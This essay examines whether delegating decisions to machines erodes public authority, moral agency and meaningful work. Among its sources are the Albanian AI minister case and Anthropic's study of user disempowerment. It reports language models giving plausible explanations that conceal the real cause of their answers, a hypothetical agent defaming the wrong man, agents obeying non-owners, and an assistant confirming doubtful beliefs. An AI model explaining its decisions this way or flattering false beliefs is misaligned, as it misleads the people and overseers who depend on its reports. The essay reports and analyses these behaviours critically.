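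Weizenbaum recounts that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered that there was nothing. Weizenbaum disagreed, because he thought human judgement grows out of having a body, a childhood and a life among other people. But he would have objected to computers judging even if McCarthy had been right. He argued that computers ought not to do some tasks, whether or not they can, above all those that require one person to respect and understand another.

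By this test, a machine may cancel a benefit when the recipient dies, but may not settle whether a hospital can hold a patient against the patient's will. Many questions fall in between, and an office can often turn them from choices into decisions by adopting a rule. If the rule is that a winter coat counts as a need every third year, a clerk who used to choose whether to grant one now only applies the rule. Legislatures routinely make such rules, often so that applicants in the same position get the same treatment. Weizenbaum gives a good reason why someone has to choose at some point, but less reason why it has to be the clerk at the counter rather than parliament.

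### Explanations owed to every citizen

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that power needs a proper procedure and a holder with a right to it, as well as a good purpose. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to establish that the procedure is proper and that the holder has that right. They can't do this if those in charge are unable to explain how their systems reach decisions. So the powerful owe an explanation to the whole community as well as to the person affected.

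A refusal letter that sets out the reasons clearly may satisfy the claimant, but on Lazar's account it does not fulfil the duty. Citizens who will never claim a benefit still need to know how the office works, because it acts in their name. Lazar's questions also help to identify what is troubling about Kela's automatic rejection of bills for missed appointments. The system is easy to explain, but it is harder to say whether the head of a development unit was the right person to introduce it.

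The explanation also has to be true, and fluent language models have made that harder to check. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models began to favour A on new questions and justified their answers with plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. An office could send every claimant a letter with reasons like these and appear to have met its duty to explain its decisions.

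Lazar and Danaher leave open whether a machine could be legitimate if people can understand it and have properly authorised it. Weizenbaum would object to some uses of a machine even if it met these conditions, and so would Brennan-Marquez and Henderson. Supporters of the view therefore disagree about whether better engineering could satisfy them.

### Albania's virtual minister

On 11 September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, announced that an AI system called Diella would become minister for public procurement. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella is meant to assess every bid for a public contract independently, to keep corruption out. Awarding a contract is an exercise of public authority because it spends money the state has taken in tax, even though it does not coerce anyone as a prison sentence does.

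The law gave Diella much less power than had been announced. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that two presidential decrees issued within days made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister. Any power therefore stayed with Rama. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down these provisions, arguing that the president had invented a new kind of ministry. The court refused by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

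The refusal was largely procedural. The court held that the decrees set no general rule that it could review and that the members lacked standing to bring a dispute over powers. It did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out. But the judges did describe Diella as a platform that helps to process data in public tenders and has no legal personality or capacity to act independently. In the words of Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026), the use of AI cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace public powers". The official who holds a power by law remains responsible for anything done through the machine. The court also wanted human oversight and a way to suspend a system if someone might have tampered with its data, according to Radio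 Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026).

Two judges dissented. They thought the court should have ruled on the substance of the case, because a minister has to be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility. In their view, presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the law on how the government is organised, so it was more than a matter of image.

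In practice, Diella seems to have decided very little. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert interviewed by DW, sees no public evidence that it makes decisions autonomously. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that Rama expected it to help evaluate tenders "eventually". Rama has also announced a second procurement system, Gjoni. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he promised that anyone with doubts will be able to check the process by hand. As far as the public can tell, Diella is a minister in name only and provides decision support at most, so Albania's experience is not evidence of what happens when a machine holds a minister's power.

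The court's principle comes close to writing this view into law. It specifies where authority lies, but an office can respect that on paper while ignoring it in practice. For example, an official who had to award every contract to whichever bidder Diella ranked first would hold the power the court described but never use it.

Rama's own case for Diella is harder to answer. MIR's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* quotes him saying that it never sleeps, needs no pay and "has no personal interests". Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think a machine should not be a judge because it has no interests at stake, but a builder who keeps losing contracts to an official's friends would want a machine for exactly that reason. Supporters of human authority have to admit that a minister who sells contracts does not wrong the builder any less for being human.

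Defenders of this view can reply that automation may only change whom a bidder has to bribe. Danaher similarly notes that people design and run most algorithms. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella, of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks. 24 Orë's *"Diella", ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* (2026) reports that the suspect tenders were for other contracts, not Diella's development, and that no court had convicted anyone. Still, a country that gave such a system real power over tenders would need to trust whoever maintained it at least as much as it had trusted the minister.

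### Officials who already work like machines

One objection is that bureaucracies have long worked like machines, as Arendt complained, so claimants lose nothing when a computer applies the same rules.

Where a statute leaves only one possible answer, parliament has already exercised the authority, so there is little left for the view to protect. But officials' work is often less mechanical than it looks. Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that teachers, police officers and welfare workers have so much discretion that their everyday routines effectively become the policy citizens encounter. Automation does not remove all this discretion. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), studied how Dutch agencies automated student grants and traffic fines, and found that much of it had passed to the people who designed the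 systems. Those designers have to decide for the whole country whether a student who goes home every weekend lives with their parents, whereas a clerk would have decided it for one student, who could have argued back.

Another version of the objection is that citizens already defer to experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Danaher agrees, but regards this as a compromise we should escape if we can, and fears that data-mining will make decisions even harder to follow. On this view a human decision-maker is necessary, but having one is not sufficient, because a rushed official who signs whatever the file recommends also fails the claimant.

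### Authority on loan

Another objection, from within democratic theory, is that voters can authorise a machine to make public decisions. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates, and most people think this is legitimate because parliament can change the law. Similarly, if a party promises to let a machine decide benefit claims, wins an election and can lose the next one, the machine's authority comes from the voters, which answers Estlund's question about what makes it boss.

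John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a legislature may not pass law-making on to anyone else, because the people gave it a power to make laws and not a power to make legislators. This would rule out a machine that wrote statutes but not one that applied them, since legislatures have always left that task to others.

Authority that is lent also has to be recoverable. Several independent Caribbean countries still send their final appeals to the Privy Council in London, whose judges mostly live under other laws. Barbados moved its appeals to the new Caribbean Court of Justice in 2005, which it could do because trained judges were ready to take over. A new government could restore the benefits office's 25 deciding posts within a year, but if the machine had been deciding for two decades, few people would remember how to weigh a doubtful medical certificate. Voters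 would also need some way to notice that the machine was doing badly. A parliamentary committee can question a central banker about a bad year, and Lazar's duty of explanation matters because the machine's decisions would need similar scrutiny.

When these conditions hold, the objection seems to succeed against Danaher's and Lazar's versions of the view. The claimant may have voted against the machine, but outvoted citizens also live under human officials they opposed. Weizenbaum, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, would reply that a majority has no right to delegate some judgements. The Privy Council is a difficult case for Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, because many people have accepted its judgements as lawful even though its judges were unlikely to stand trial in Kingston or Bridgetown. But critics have complained about this distance for decades, which suggests that it troubles people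 even when they accept the court's rulings.

### Why a factory job is different

None of these arguments applies neatly to replacing a welder with a robot. A welder has no authority over the people who will drive the car, so nobody needs to ask what gives the welder the right to join two panels. The buyer wants a sound weld and can choose another make if this one looks poor, but someone claiming a benefit can't go to another state for it, and a defendant can't decline a sentence.

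The two kinds of automation also give different people grounds for complaint. When a factory replaces its welders, they lose things that were their own: a wage, a skill that employers paid for, and perhaps the company of colleagues. They may have a serious grievance, especially if the firm broke a promise or left them poor. When a machine takes over decisions in a benefits office, the complaint under this view belongs to claimants and citizens, most of whom never worked there. The clerk held the authority in trust for the public and has no more right to keep it than a retiring judge has. Paying a dismissed clerk generously would therefore do nothing for the claimant.

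The nearest counterpart in a factory is the supervisor, who holds power over others by assigning shifts, timing breaks and dismissing people. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Private Government* (2017) that employers govern their workers. Danaher's warehouse is an example, since the algorithm directs workers who can't follow how it makes decisions. If Anderson is right, replacing the supervisor with a program raises questions about authority that replacing a welder does not. Employers usually answer that workers who dislike how the firm is run can leave. Whether that answer is fair depends largely on how many other jobs there are.

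## The view that delegating choices and actions weakens moral agency

Some philosophers think that people who let a machine decide personal matters, such as how much to give to charity or whether to forgive a friend, lose practice at being moral agents. The arguments for human officials do not apply to these decisions, because making them requires no public authority and delegating them takes nothing away from claimants or citizens. A moral agent can act and answer for what it does, while a moral patient has interests that count but, in that role, is only acted on by others. A newborn baby is a patient and not yet an agent, and most adults are both.

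### What Danaher thinks people will lose

Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, argues that reliance on machines will make people less able and less willing to act as responsible agents. He accepts that people will probably always remain moral agents, but expects them to exercise their agency less because machines will reduce both the need and the desire to do so. He compares agency to a muscle that wastes away without use.

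People who delegate choices and actions to machines lose chances to use their moral agency and, in time, some of the ability to use it. In his abstract, Danaher goes further and says that machines reduce people to moral patients, but his argument supports only the milder claim. People who have merely stopped paying attention can still deserve blame, which would be impossible if they were no longer moral agents.

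The first of the argument's two premises is that anything that suppresses moral agency threatens the basic values of liberal democracies. Danaher points out that in the Greek tradition, a good life consists in developing traits such as courage and honesty. He adds that liberal states leave people alone because they can run their own lives, and that much moral progress has consisted in recognising slaves and women as agents. Only the point about the Greek tradition clearly supports his premise. A state can respect people's capacity to run their lives whether or not they use it, just as citizens who never vote keep the right to vote.

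The other premise is that current trends in robotics and AI are likely to suppress moral agency. Danaher grants that losing one way to exercise it may do no harm. A self-driving car removes a chance to show care for other road users, but its owner may put the saved attention to better use. He therefore has to show that machines are taking away all the main ways to exercise moral agency.

He begins with work, where people provide for their families, meet other people's needs and develop virtues. A basic income would replace the wage, but he thinks it would also make people more like patients, since they would receive money instead of earning it by producing something. The unemployed might turn to politics and government instead, but officials there increasingly follow algorithms. An official who signs a refusal of benefits based on a recommendation he can't understand or challenge exercises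 very little moral agency.

In private life, Danaher points to dating sites that choose people's partners and devices that prompt them to exercise. He fears that people will hand over the hard thinking through which they come to understand their reasons and learn to persevere. His evidence is weakest here, because someone whose watch reminds them to go running still has to do the running.

If Danaher is right, losing a job and losing the power to make decisions are the same kind of loss, because each takes away an outlet for moral agency. When a benefits office automates its decisions, this happens both to the clerks it dismisses and to those who stay to read out the machine's results. Defenders of human authority, by contrast, think replacing a welder raises different problems from replacing a judge. Danaher does not think all work is good for agency, though, and allows that someone with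 better outlets could gain from losing a miserable job.

### Chan's two objections

Berman Chan, in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, replies that Danaher relies on two undefended assumptions, one of which is that AI will be friendly. Chan argues that if machines competed with people for resources, people would have to resist, and resisting would exercise their moral agency. If the machines won, the problem would be extinction rather than passivity.

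This objection has limited force against Danaher's argument. Employers can replace workers with machines that have no aims of their own, so the trends he describes do not require a takeover. He could also restate his conclusion as a warning about what happens even if AI is friendly. Krook (2025) takes a similar approach in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagining an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and comparing the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes over the affairs of someone who cannot manage them. Once the guardian reliably decides better, people who insist on choosing for themselves get worse results, and those who stop lose the skill of choosing.

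Chan's stronger objection is that Danaher shows people will be tempted to rely on AI assistants for decisions and motivation, but not that most will give in. They might exercise their agency by deciding how much to delegate. Chan cites Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine would give its users any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives, yet many readers say they would refuse to plug in, because they want to live their own lives and have a real character. Chan admits that people with such intentions may still give in when tested, but thinks Danaher has to show that they will.

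Nozick's readers face a single dramatic choice, whereas an assistant's user makes hundreds of small ones, none of which feels like giving up control. People may also prefer whatever they are used to. Felipe De Brigard's *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) asked students to imagine they were already in Nozick's machine and could leave. Nearly half of those who were told nothing about their life outside chose to stay. But answers about an imaginary machine are weak evidence for either side about how people will treat real assistants.

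### Practical wisdom and practice

Danaher's comparison with a muscle resembles Aristotle's view in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people develop practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, by exercising it often, at first under someone else's guidance. Practical wisdom is the ability to see what a particular situation requires and to act on it, which no set of rules can supply. When a colleague asks for a loan, for example, a generous person weighs how badly he needs the money, whether questions would humiliate him, and what her own family can spare.

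According to the argument against delegation, people make many of their practical judgements at work, where they hire, lend, mark essays and discipline staff. If machines take over these judgements, people get less practice and become worse at judging. The decline may spread beyond work, so that a manager who no longer weighs applicants' stories also becomes worse at weighing her children's. This harm to the people who used to decide could occur even if machines decide more fairly than they did.

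In *Practical Wisdom* (2010), Barry Schwartz and Kenneth Sharpe describe the case of Lois Forer, a Pennsylvania judge. A man who had lost his job and feared for his family robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. Forer gave him less than the minimum sentence and let him out during the day to work. When a higher court made her impose the minimum, she did so and then resigned. A fixed sentencing rule can thus prevent a judge from using her own judgement, as a machine might. The case shows that Forer minded this loss, but not that it weakened her judgement, since she resigned before that could happen.

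Some evidence suggests that professional skills deteriorate when people rely on AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline, and spotting a growth depends more on a trained eye than on practical wisdom. It remains a conjecture that people who exercise less judgement at work become worse at moral judgement at home.

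Having people make decisions for the sake of practice can also be unfair to those the decisions affect. If a machine would treat loan applicants more fairly than a bank manager, a bank that kept the manager deciding for this reason would give applicants worse decisions for the sake of the manager's character. Defenders can answer that people need to make only some judgements themselves, and that a society whose members judge badly will eventually treat applicants badly too. This answer is most convincing for private choices, where the people who get the practice also suffer most of the harm from their mistakes.

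### Whether the argument covers skills lost with a job

A glassblower replaced by a machine will also lose skill through disuse, but Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from craft, the skill of making things. He notes that a deliberate mistake reflects better on a person's craft than an accidental one, but worse on their practical wisdom. A potter who spoils a pot on purpose may still be skilled, but someone who deliberately cheats a friend is not acting wisely. The potter can also give up pottery without becoming a worse person, whereas someone who loses practical wisdom will make worse choices in every part of life.

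The argument applies to a lost job only to the extent that the job required practical judgement. A loan officer who has to decide whether to believe a struggling shopkeeper loses a good deal of practice in judgement when the bank dismisses her, and she loses the same practice if she keeps her job but a machine makes the decisions. A dishwasher who is replaced may lose little such practice, but can still lose an income and a place among colleagues. Unemployed people also continue to use judgement in dealing with neighbours and children, unless they delegate those decisions too.

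### One agent, two results

Suppose a tenant moves out and her landlord keeps the deposit. She tells an AI agent to get the money back. The agent is a program that can browse the web, write to people and fill in forms with little supervision. She gives it access to her email and social media accounts and goes to work.

In one version of the story, the agent confuses the landlord with another man of the same name. It posts a warning that the landlord steals from tenants and sends it to two of his clients, one of whom drops him. The tenant never saw the post, and the developers did not foresee it.

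In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may fairly be to blame when a machine that keeps learning causes harm. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them could control it, but neither can predict what a machine will do if it goes on learning. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

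In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to an autonomous weapon that attacks surrendering soldiers. Its programmers may have warned of the risk, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Unlike Matthias, Sparrow thought armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

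In the other version, the agent identifies the right landlord. It compares the tenant's lease with the law and discovers that the landlord missed the deadline for justifying his deductions. It also finds 12 former tenants with the same complaint and, with their consent, files a joint claim. They all get their money back. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes this kind of benefit. Many people put up with unfair treatment because they lack the time or information to respond, or cannot coordinate with others, and agents could help with all three problems.

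It is hard to say who achieved this. Danaher and Sven Nyholm use the term "achievement gap" for a good result of automated work for which no person can fairly take credit. On their account, the size of an achievement depends on the value of the result, how far it was due to the person rather than luck, the effort or sacrifice it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. The tenant voluntarily brought about something valuable, but she contributed only one sentence, with almost no effort or sacrifice. The developers worked hard, but they had never heard of her landlord. Similarly, the programmers of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, built the system but did not find its winning moves.

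Danaher and Nyholm present achievement gaps as the reverse of responsibility gaps. Daniel Tigard, in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, shares their concern about meaningful work but replies that this comparison rests on conceptual ambiguities. The two gaps affect people differently. The man whom the agent defamed needs someone to withdraw the accusation and pay for the lost contract, whereas the 13 tenants have their deposits whether or not anyone deserves praise. Missing credit matters mainly to someone who wanted to accomplish something, which is why Danaher and Nyholm worry about it in paid work, where people spend much of their lives. Even there, a gap in one task doesn't have to reduce a person's overall achievement, since the tenant could use the freed time to found a tenants' union.

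### Who can still answer for the agent

Critics of the idea of responsibility gaps reply that designers, owners and users can still answer for both results. The developers could not have predicted this post, but they could have predicted that an agent with a social media account would sometimes post something false, and could have made it ask before posting. The tenant chose to give the agent her accounts and an open-ended instruction. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the agent as a focal point of responsibility, but only as a proxy for the intentions of its author or designer.

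Courts can take the same approach. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) cites a February 2024 tribunal ruling that held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's mistake. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling.

Such rulings can compensate the victim without settling who deserves blame. A firm may owe damages even if none of its staff did anything wrong, much as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that nobody could have expected. Matthias's moral point can therefore still hold even if the law closes the gap in compensation. But ordinary accidents can also leave nobody to blame, and people accept this more readily if whoever profits from the risk also pays for the harm. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

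The reply also assumes that the victim can find the responsible person. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that the law already deals with human agents who act for someone else, the principal, and with whether outsiders know that there is a principal. The defamed man may not know that software wrote the post. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found 30 items in its sample in which an agent's effects on outsiders were clearly visible, but the outsiders were rarely notified or given a way to challenge the agent's actions. Even when everyone involved has been identified, it can be unclear who is responsible. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which describes agents carrying out requests from people other than their owners, leaves open whether the owner, the requester or the organisation that deployed the agent should answer for the harm.

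Credit for the good result can go to the same people. If the tenant checked the lease, made sure the claim was fair and approved the joint action, she deserves about as much credit as a client who instructs a good lawyer. The developers deserve some credit too.

None of this removes Danaher's worry, because a person can answer for a decision without having thought about it. The tenant might accept full responsibility for everything her agent does and still exercise no judgement all week. Her agency depends on how much of the plan is hers. Danaher says that an ordinary car enhances its driver's agency because it helps the driver carry out a plan. An agent that files a claim the tenant has considered also enhances her agency, and she might have given up without it. In the harmful version, she set the goal but let the agent choose the means, including whether to accuse someone in public, the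 choice that most needed a person's judgement.

### What people hand over to a chatbot

Chan asked for evidence that people will rely on AI too much. Sharma, McCain and colleagues offer some in *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), drawn from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Sharma and McCain, two of the four authors, worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product.

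They took a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each for three patterns, from none to severe. In a test on 50 conversations, its ratings matched a human's exactly 74 per cent of the time and were within one level 96 per cent of the time.

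Sharma and colleagues measured what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead a user to false beliefs, moral judgements that are not really the user's own, or actions that conflict with the user's values. The approximate rates below come from their paper and Anthropic's summary of it.

| Pattern | Typical sign | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a doubtful belief | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
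| Value judgement distortion | The user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user lets Claude make or script a personal choice | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Action distortion comes closest to what Danaher fears. It was the most common pattern at the mild and moderate levels but the least common at the severe level, where users hand over many decisions in several parts of their lives. Typically, people asked for the exact words to send to a partner or relative and appeared to send them unchanged. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least one of the three patterns at a moderate or severe level, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

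These rates give Chan some support, since most conversations showed no sign of people handing over their judgement. But those who did usually asked Claude what to do and seldom objected to the answer, and Anthropic concludes that they gave up their agency voluntarily rather than having Claude override it. Danaher expected machines to weaken agency this way, by tempting people to give it up.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three patterns received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's words or adopted its moral judgements, often with signs of regret. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, perhaps because they had not noticed the mistake. People who rate conversations may not be typical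 users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

Chat records rarely show a user's real values, or whether the user sent the message and regretted it later. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so a rate of one in 6,000 could reflect many people doing something once or a few people doing it constantly. They also did not compare Claude's users with people who take every problem to a friend or an astrologer. And they measured what might result from a conversation, not whether users were losing the ability to decide. Their findings are therefore evidence about people's willingness to delegate, but cannot show whether moral agency weakens with disuse.

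Sharma and colleagues consider deference disempowering only when it leads to false beliefs, borrowed moral judgements or actions against one's own values. Children can defer to parents, and patients can reasonably treat doctors as authorities, without being disempowered. They treat lost skills in the same way. A sailor who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars is no less empowered, but someone who can no longer tell what matters to them has been disempowered.

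By this test, a woman loses nothing if she asks an assistant which charity to support and follows a well-founded answer that fits her values. Danaher would say that she uses her agency less than if she had worked out the answer herself, and an Aristotelian would add that she misses some practice. This hardly matters for one question, but if she settles every such question this way for ten years, the test becomes hard to apply. The test compares her actions with her values, and Sharma and colleagues believe that people have to discover their values for themselves. If people do that largely by making choices, she may have few settled values left with which to judge the assistant's advice.

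## The view that work is itself a place of judgement and participation

Danaher treats a job as one of several outlets for moral agency, and thinks that someone with better outlets might gain by losing it. Other writers think paid work matters more. Most adults make many of their decisions at work, and it is also where they most often have to settle things with people who are neither relatives nor friends. If these writers are right, people could lose much of their say when their jobs are automated, even if their country keeps machines out of its courts and elections.

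On this view, jobs contain decisions, so automating a job automates those decisions too. Holding a job is also a way of taking part in society, even when the job involves few decisions. A night cleaner decides little about how a hospital runs, but the surgeons can't operate without her, and she has colleagues, a contract and someone to complain to. Judith Shklar argued in *American Citizenship* (1991) that Americans have long treated earning, as well as voting, as the mark of a full citizen.

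*The Task of Critique is to Question the Ontological Premises* (Alexandratos and Costa, 2023) is an interview with the philosopher Axel Honneth, who comes from the Ruhr, a German region of coal mines and steelworks. He recalls that Arthur Miller's *Death of a Salesman* affected him strongly when he was young. In his description of the play, a father who loses his job becomes invisible to other people and is too ashamed to tell his family. Honneth contrasts his own interest in work with Aristotle's belief that work was necessary but not good, a belief that also underlies Arendt's ranking of action above labour.

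### Planning a task and carrying it out

Harry Braverman, an American coppersmith who became a publisher, described in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) how workers can lose the chance to use their judgement long before they lose their jobs. He started from Marx's remark that even a bad architect differs from the best bee, because the architect pictures the building before putting it up. Since people can picture a result in advance, one person can plan a task and another can carry it out. Braverman argued that managers use this separation to take planning away from workers.

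He found the most open account of the method in the writings of Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who promoted "scientific management" around 1900. Managers study how skilled workers do a job and collect the knowledge that the workers have kept among themselves. They move the planning into an office, then give each worker detailed instructions on what to do, how to do it and how long to take.

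Taylor's favourite example was a labourer he called Schmidt, who loaded iron at a Pennsylvania steelworks. A man with a watch told Schmidt when to lift, walk and rest. His daily load rose from 12½ tons to 47½, and his daily pay from $1.15 to $1.85. Schmidt kept his job and earned more, but he no longer decided how to pace his work. Historians have since shown that Taylor embellished the story, but it makes clear that he wanted managers to make such decisions for workers.

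A skilled machinist used to read a drawing, choose the cutting speed and guide the tool. Under numerical control, which spread after the Second World War, a programmer in an office prepared a tape that the machine followed, while an operator loaded the metal and watched. David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) describes an alternative called record-playback, in which the machine recorded a machinist's movements and repeated them. This would have kept the programming on the shop floor. Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control partly because it moved the decisions to the office, so machinists lost those decisions partly through managers' choice and not only because the work was automated.

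Braverman's account also explains why workers often lose the chance to use their judgement before they lose their jobs. Once an office has written down every step, the company can hire someone cheaper to follow the steps, or build a machine to do so. In the benefits office, a manager might issue a checklist that fixes what counts as a doubtful medical certificate, and a machine might replace the clerks five years later. Someone who objects only when the machine arrives is too late to prevent most of the loss of judgement, which happened when the clerks began following the checklist.

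Cole, Cant and colleagues (2022), in *Politics by Automatic Means?*, warn that AI exposes workers to "digital Taylorism", and complain that writers on AI ethics rarely discuss it. Their search for AI ethics and work found 309 social-science publications, of which only 58 dealt with employment. They say the debate considers how AI affects people as citizens and consumers, but not as workers. On their account, separating labour from decisions has left a gap between the experts on each. Companies that assign work through an app fall into that gap. *Recognition and Work in the Platform Economy* finds that these companies promise flexibility and autonomy but create working conditions that undercut both. A courier may choose her hours while the app chooses her route and her next customer.

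Employers do not always behave as Braverman expected. Andrew Friedman pointed out in *Industry and Labour* (1977) that managers who depend on their workers' goodwill often give them more freedom, which he called "responsible autonomy". Recent AI also complicates the order of events in Braverman's account, because a system that learns from examples can copy a radiologist's results without anyone first writing down the radiologist's method. A worker could therefore lose the judgement and the job at the same time.

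### Jobs that carry a share in government

Some workers make decisions that bind the public. Lipsky argued that front-line officials effectively make policy through their daily routines, and he explained why rules cannot prevent this. Their cases vary too much for instructions to cover, and many require someone to look at a person and respond. Their official goals conflict, and they never have enough time for everyone. A welfare worker with 60 families to visit and time for 20 has to choose among them, and for the families her choice is the government's policy.

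Each of the 200 clerks in the benefits office therefore has a small share in government. Steven Maynard-Moody and Michael Musheno collected stories from police officers, teachers and counsellors for *Cops, Teachers, Counselors* (2003). These workers mostly described themselves as responding to the person in front of them rather than acting as agents of the state. They would bend rules for people they thought deserving and apply them strictly to others.

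A claimant whom the clerk dislikes might well prefer a machine. Lipsky also found that overworked officials ration their help and favour clients who are likely to succeed. So a share in government can be badly used, as a vote can, and the clerk's right to it is weaker than a voter's. Someone who sees work as participation can accept that the clerk holds it in trust for the public and still think it matters how many people hold the trust. If 200 people from the towns they serve each decide five claims a day, more of the public takes part in governing than if a small team writes the rules for every claim. (Front-line staff can also refuse to carry out an order, but that is a matter of leverage.)

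When a machine takes over a clerk's claims, the clerk loses both some work and a part in public affairs, and the two losses are hard to separate. Few jobs are like this, so the case for treating a welder's job as participation needs a different argument.

### Fair work as a condition of democracy

Honneth makes a more general argument in *The Working Sovereign*, published in German in 2023 and in English in 2024. The book expands on lectures he gave in Berlin in 2021, according to Harcourt's *Introduction to Coöperism 12/13 with Axel Honneth*. In a passage quoted in the Mises Institute's *An Honneth Effort*, Honneth complains that almost all theories of democracy ignore that most of the sovereign people are workers.

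According to Altreiter and Glassner's *Demokratiepolitische Perspektiven auf Arbeit*, Honneth distinguishes three traditions of criticising work under capitalism. Critics in Marx's tradition say that such work prevents people from using their human abilities. Republicans, in the philosophical sense, object that it subjects people to a private employer's whims. Honneth prefers the third tradition, which asks whether work leaves people able to take part in politics, because both of the other complaints matter to that question. His argument has four steps.

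1. A democracy promises all its citizens an equal chance to take part in forming political decisions.
2. A legal right to take part is not enough, since people also need time, security, confidence and practice to use it.
3. Work takes up so much of people's time, and affects their income and standing so much, that it does a great deal to build or damage these abilities.
4. A democracy must therefore, by its own principles, keep working conditions above a minimum standard.

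The table lists Honneth's five conditions, gives his reason for each as Altreiter and Glassner report it, and shows how each applies to two clerks from the benefits office.

| Condition | Why a citizen needs it | Clerk who loses the post | Clerk who stays while a machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic independence | People in constant crisis can't plan for themselves or for society | Loses it, unless benefits are secure | Keeps it |
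| Free time | Informing oneself and arguing with others take time, and so does recovering from work | Gains hours | Gains none, unless the working day gets shorter |
| Recognition | People whose work others value are more confident that their opinions deserve a hearing | Loses the esteem that came with the post | May lose some, because results no longer depend on the clerk |
| Practice in cooperating and being heard | People learn democratic habits by having a say in how they organise their work | Loses colleagues and staff meetings | Keeps colleagues, but has a say only if managers consult the staff |
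| Mental stimulation | Monotonous, solitary tasks make people's thinking less flexible over time | Depends on what the clerk does next | Loses the most demanding part of the day |

The clerk who stays has full pay and the same right to vote as before, but may be worse off on three of the five conditions. Honneth's argument therefore counts against a clean division between losing work and losing a say. By the same argument, a machine that shortened the working day or took over only the dull tasks would help people meet the conditions.

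The third step is a causal claim, and there is some evidence for it. Carole Pateman made a similar claim in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970). *Spillover effect of workplace democracy* explains that she rejected the idea that voters' apathy means an elite has to run a democracy, and argued that voters are apathetic because they have so few chances to take part. Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler interviewed about 700 American men in 1964 and again in 1974. They found that complex work made the men's thinking more flexible, and that men who thought flexibly moved into more complex work.

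Sherry Jueyu Wu and Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested the claim by experiment in *Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority* (2020). They studied 97 work groups, with 1,924 workers, at a Chinese factory and an American university. Randomly chosen groups held a 20-minute meeting each week for six weeks in which the supervisor stepped aside and the workers discussed problems and goals. The other groups met as usual. A month after the meetings ended, workers from the participatory groups were less deferential to authority in society and more willing to take part in political and family decisions.

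Two hours of meetings is a very small change, so the result is encouraging for Honneth, though a month is too short to show that the effect lasts. The result supports his condition about being heard more than the one about mental stimulation, because the workers' tasks stayed the same. It also suggests why workplaces might encourage participation better than institutions created for that purpose. Wu and Paluck note that aid organisations have often set up new local bodies to involve citizens, with mixed success, whereas the participants in their study already met every day and identified with their group.

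### Pope Leo XIV on judgement and work

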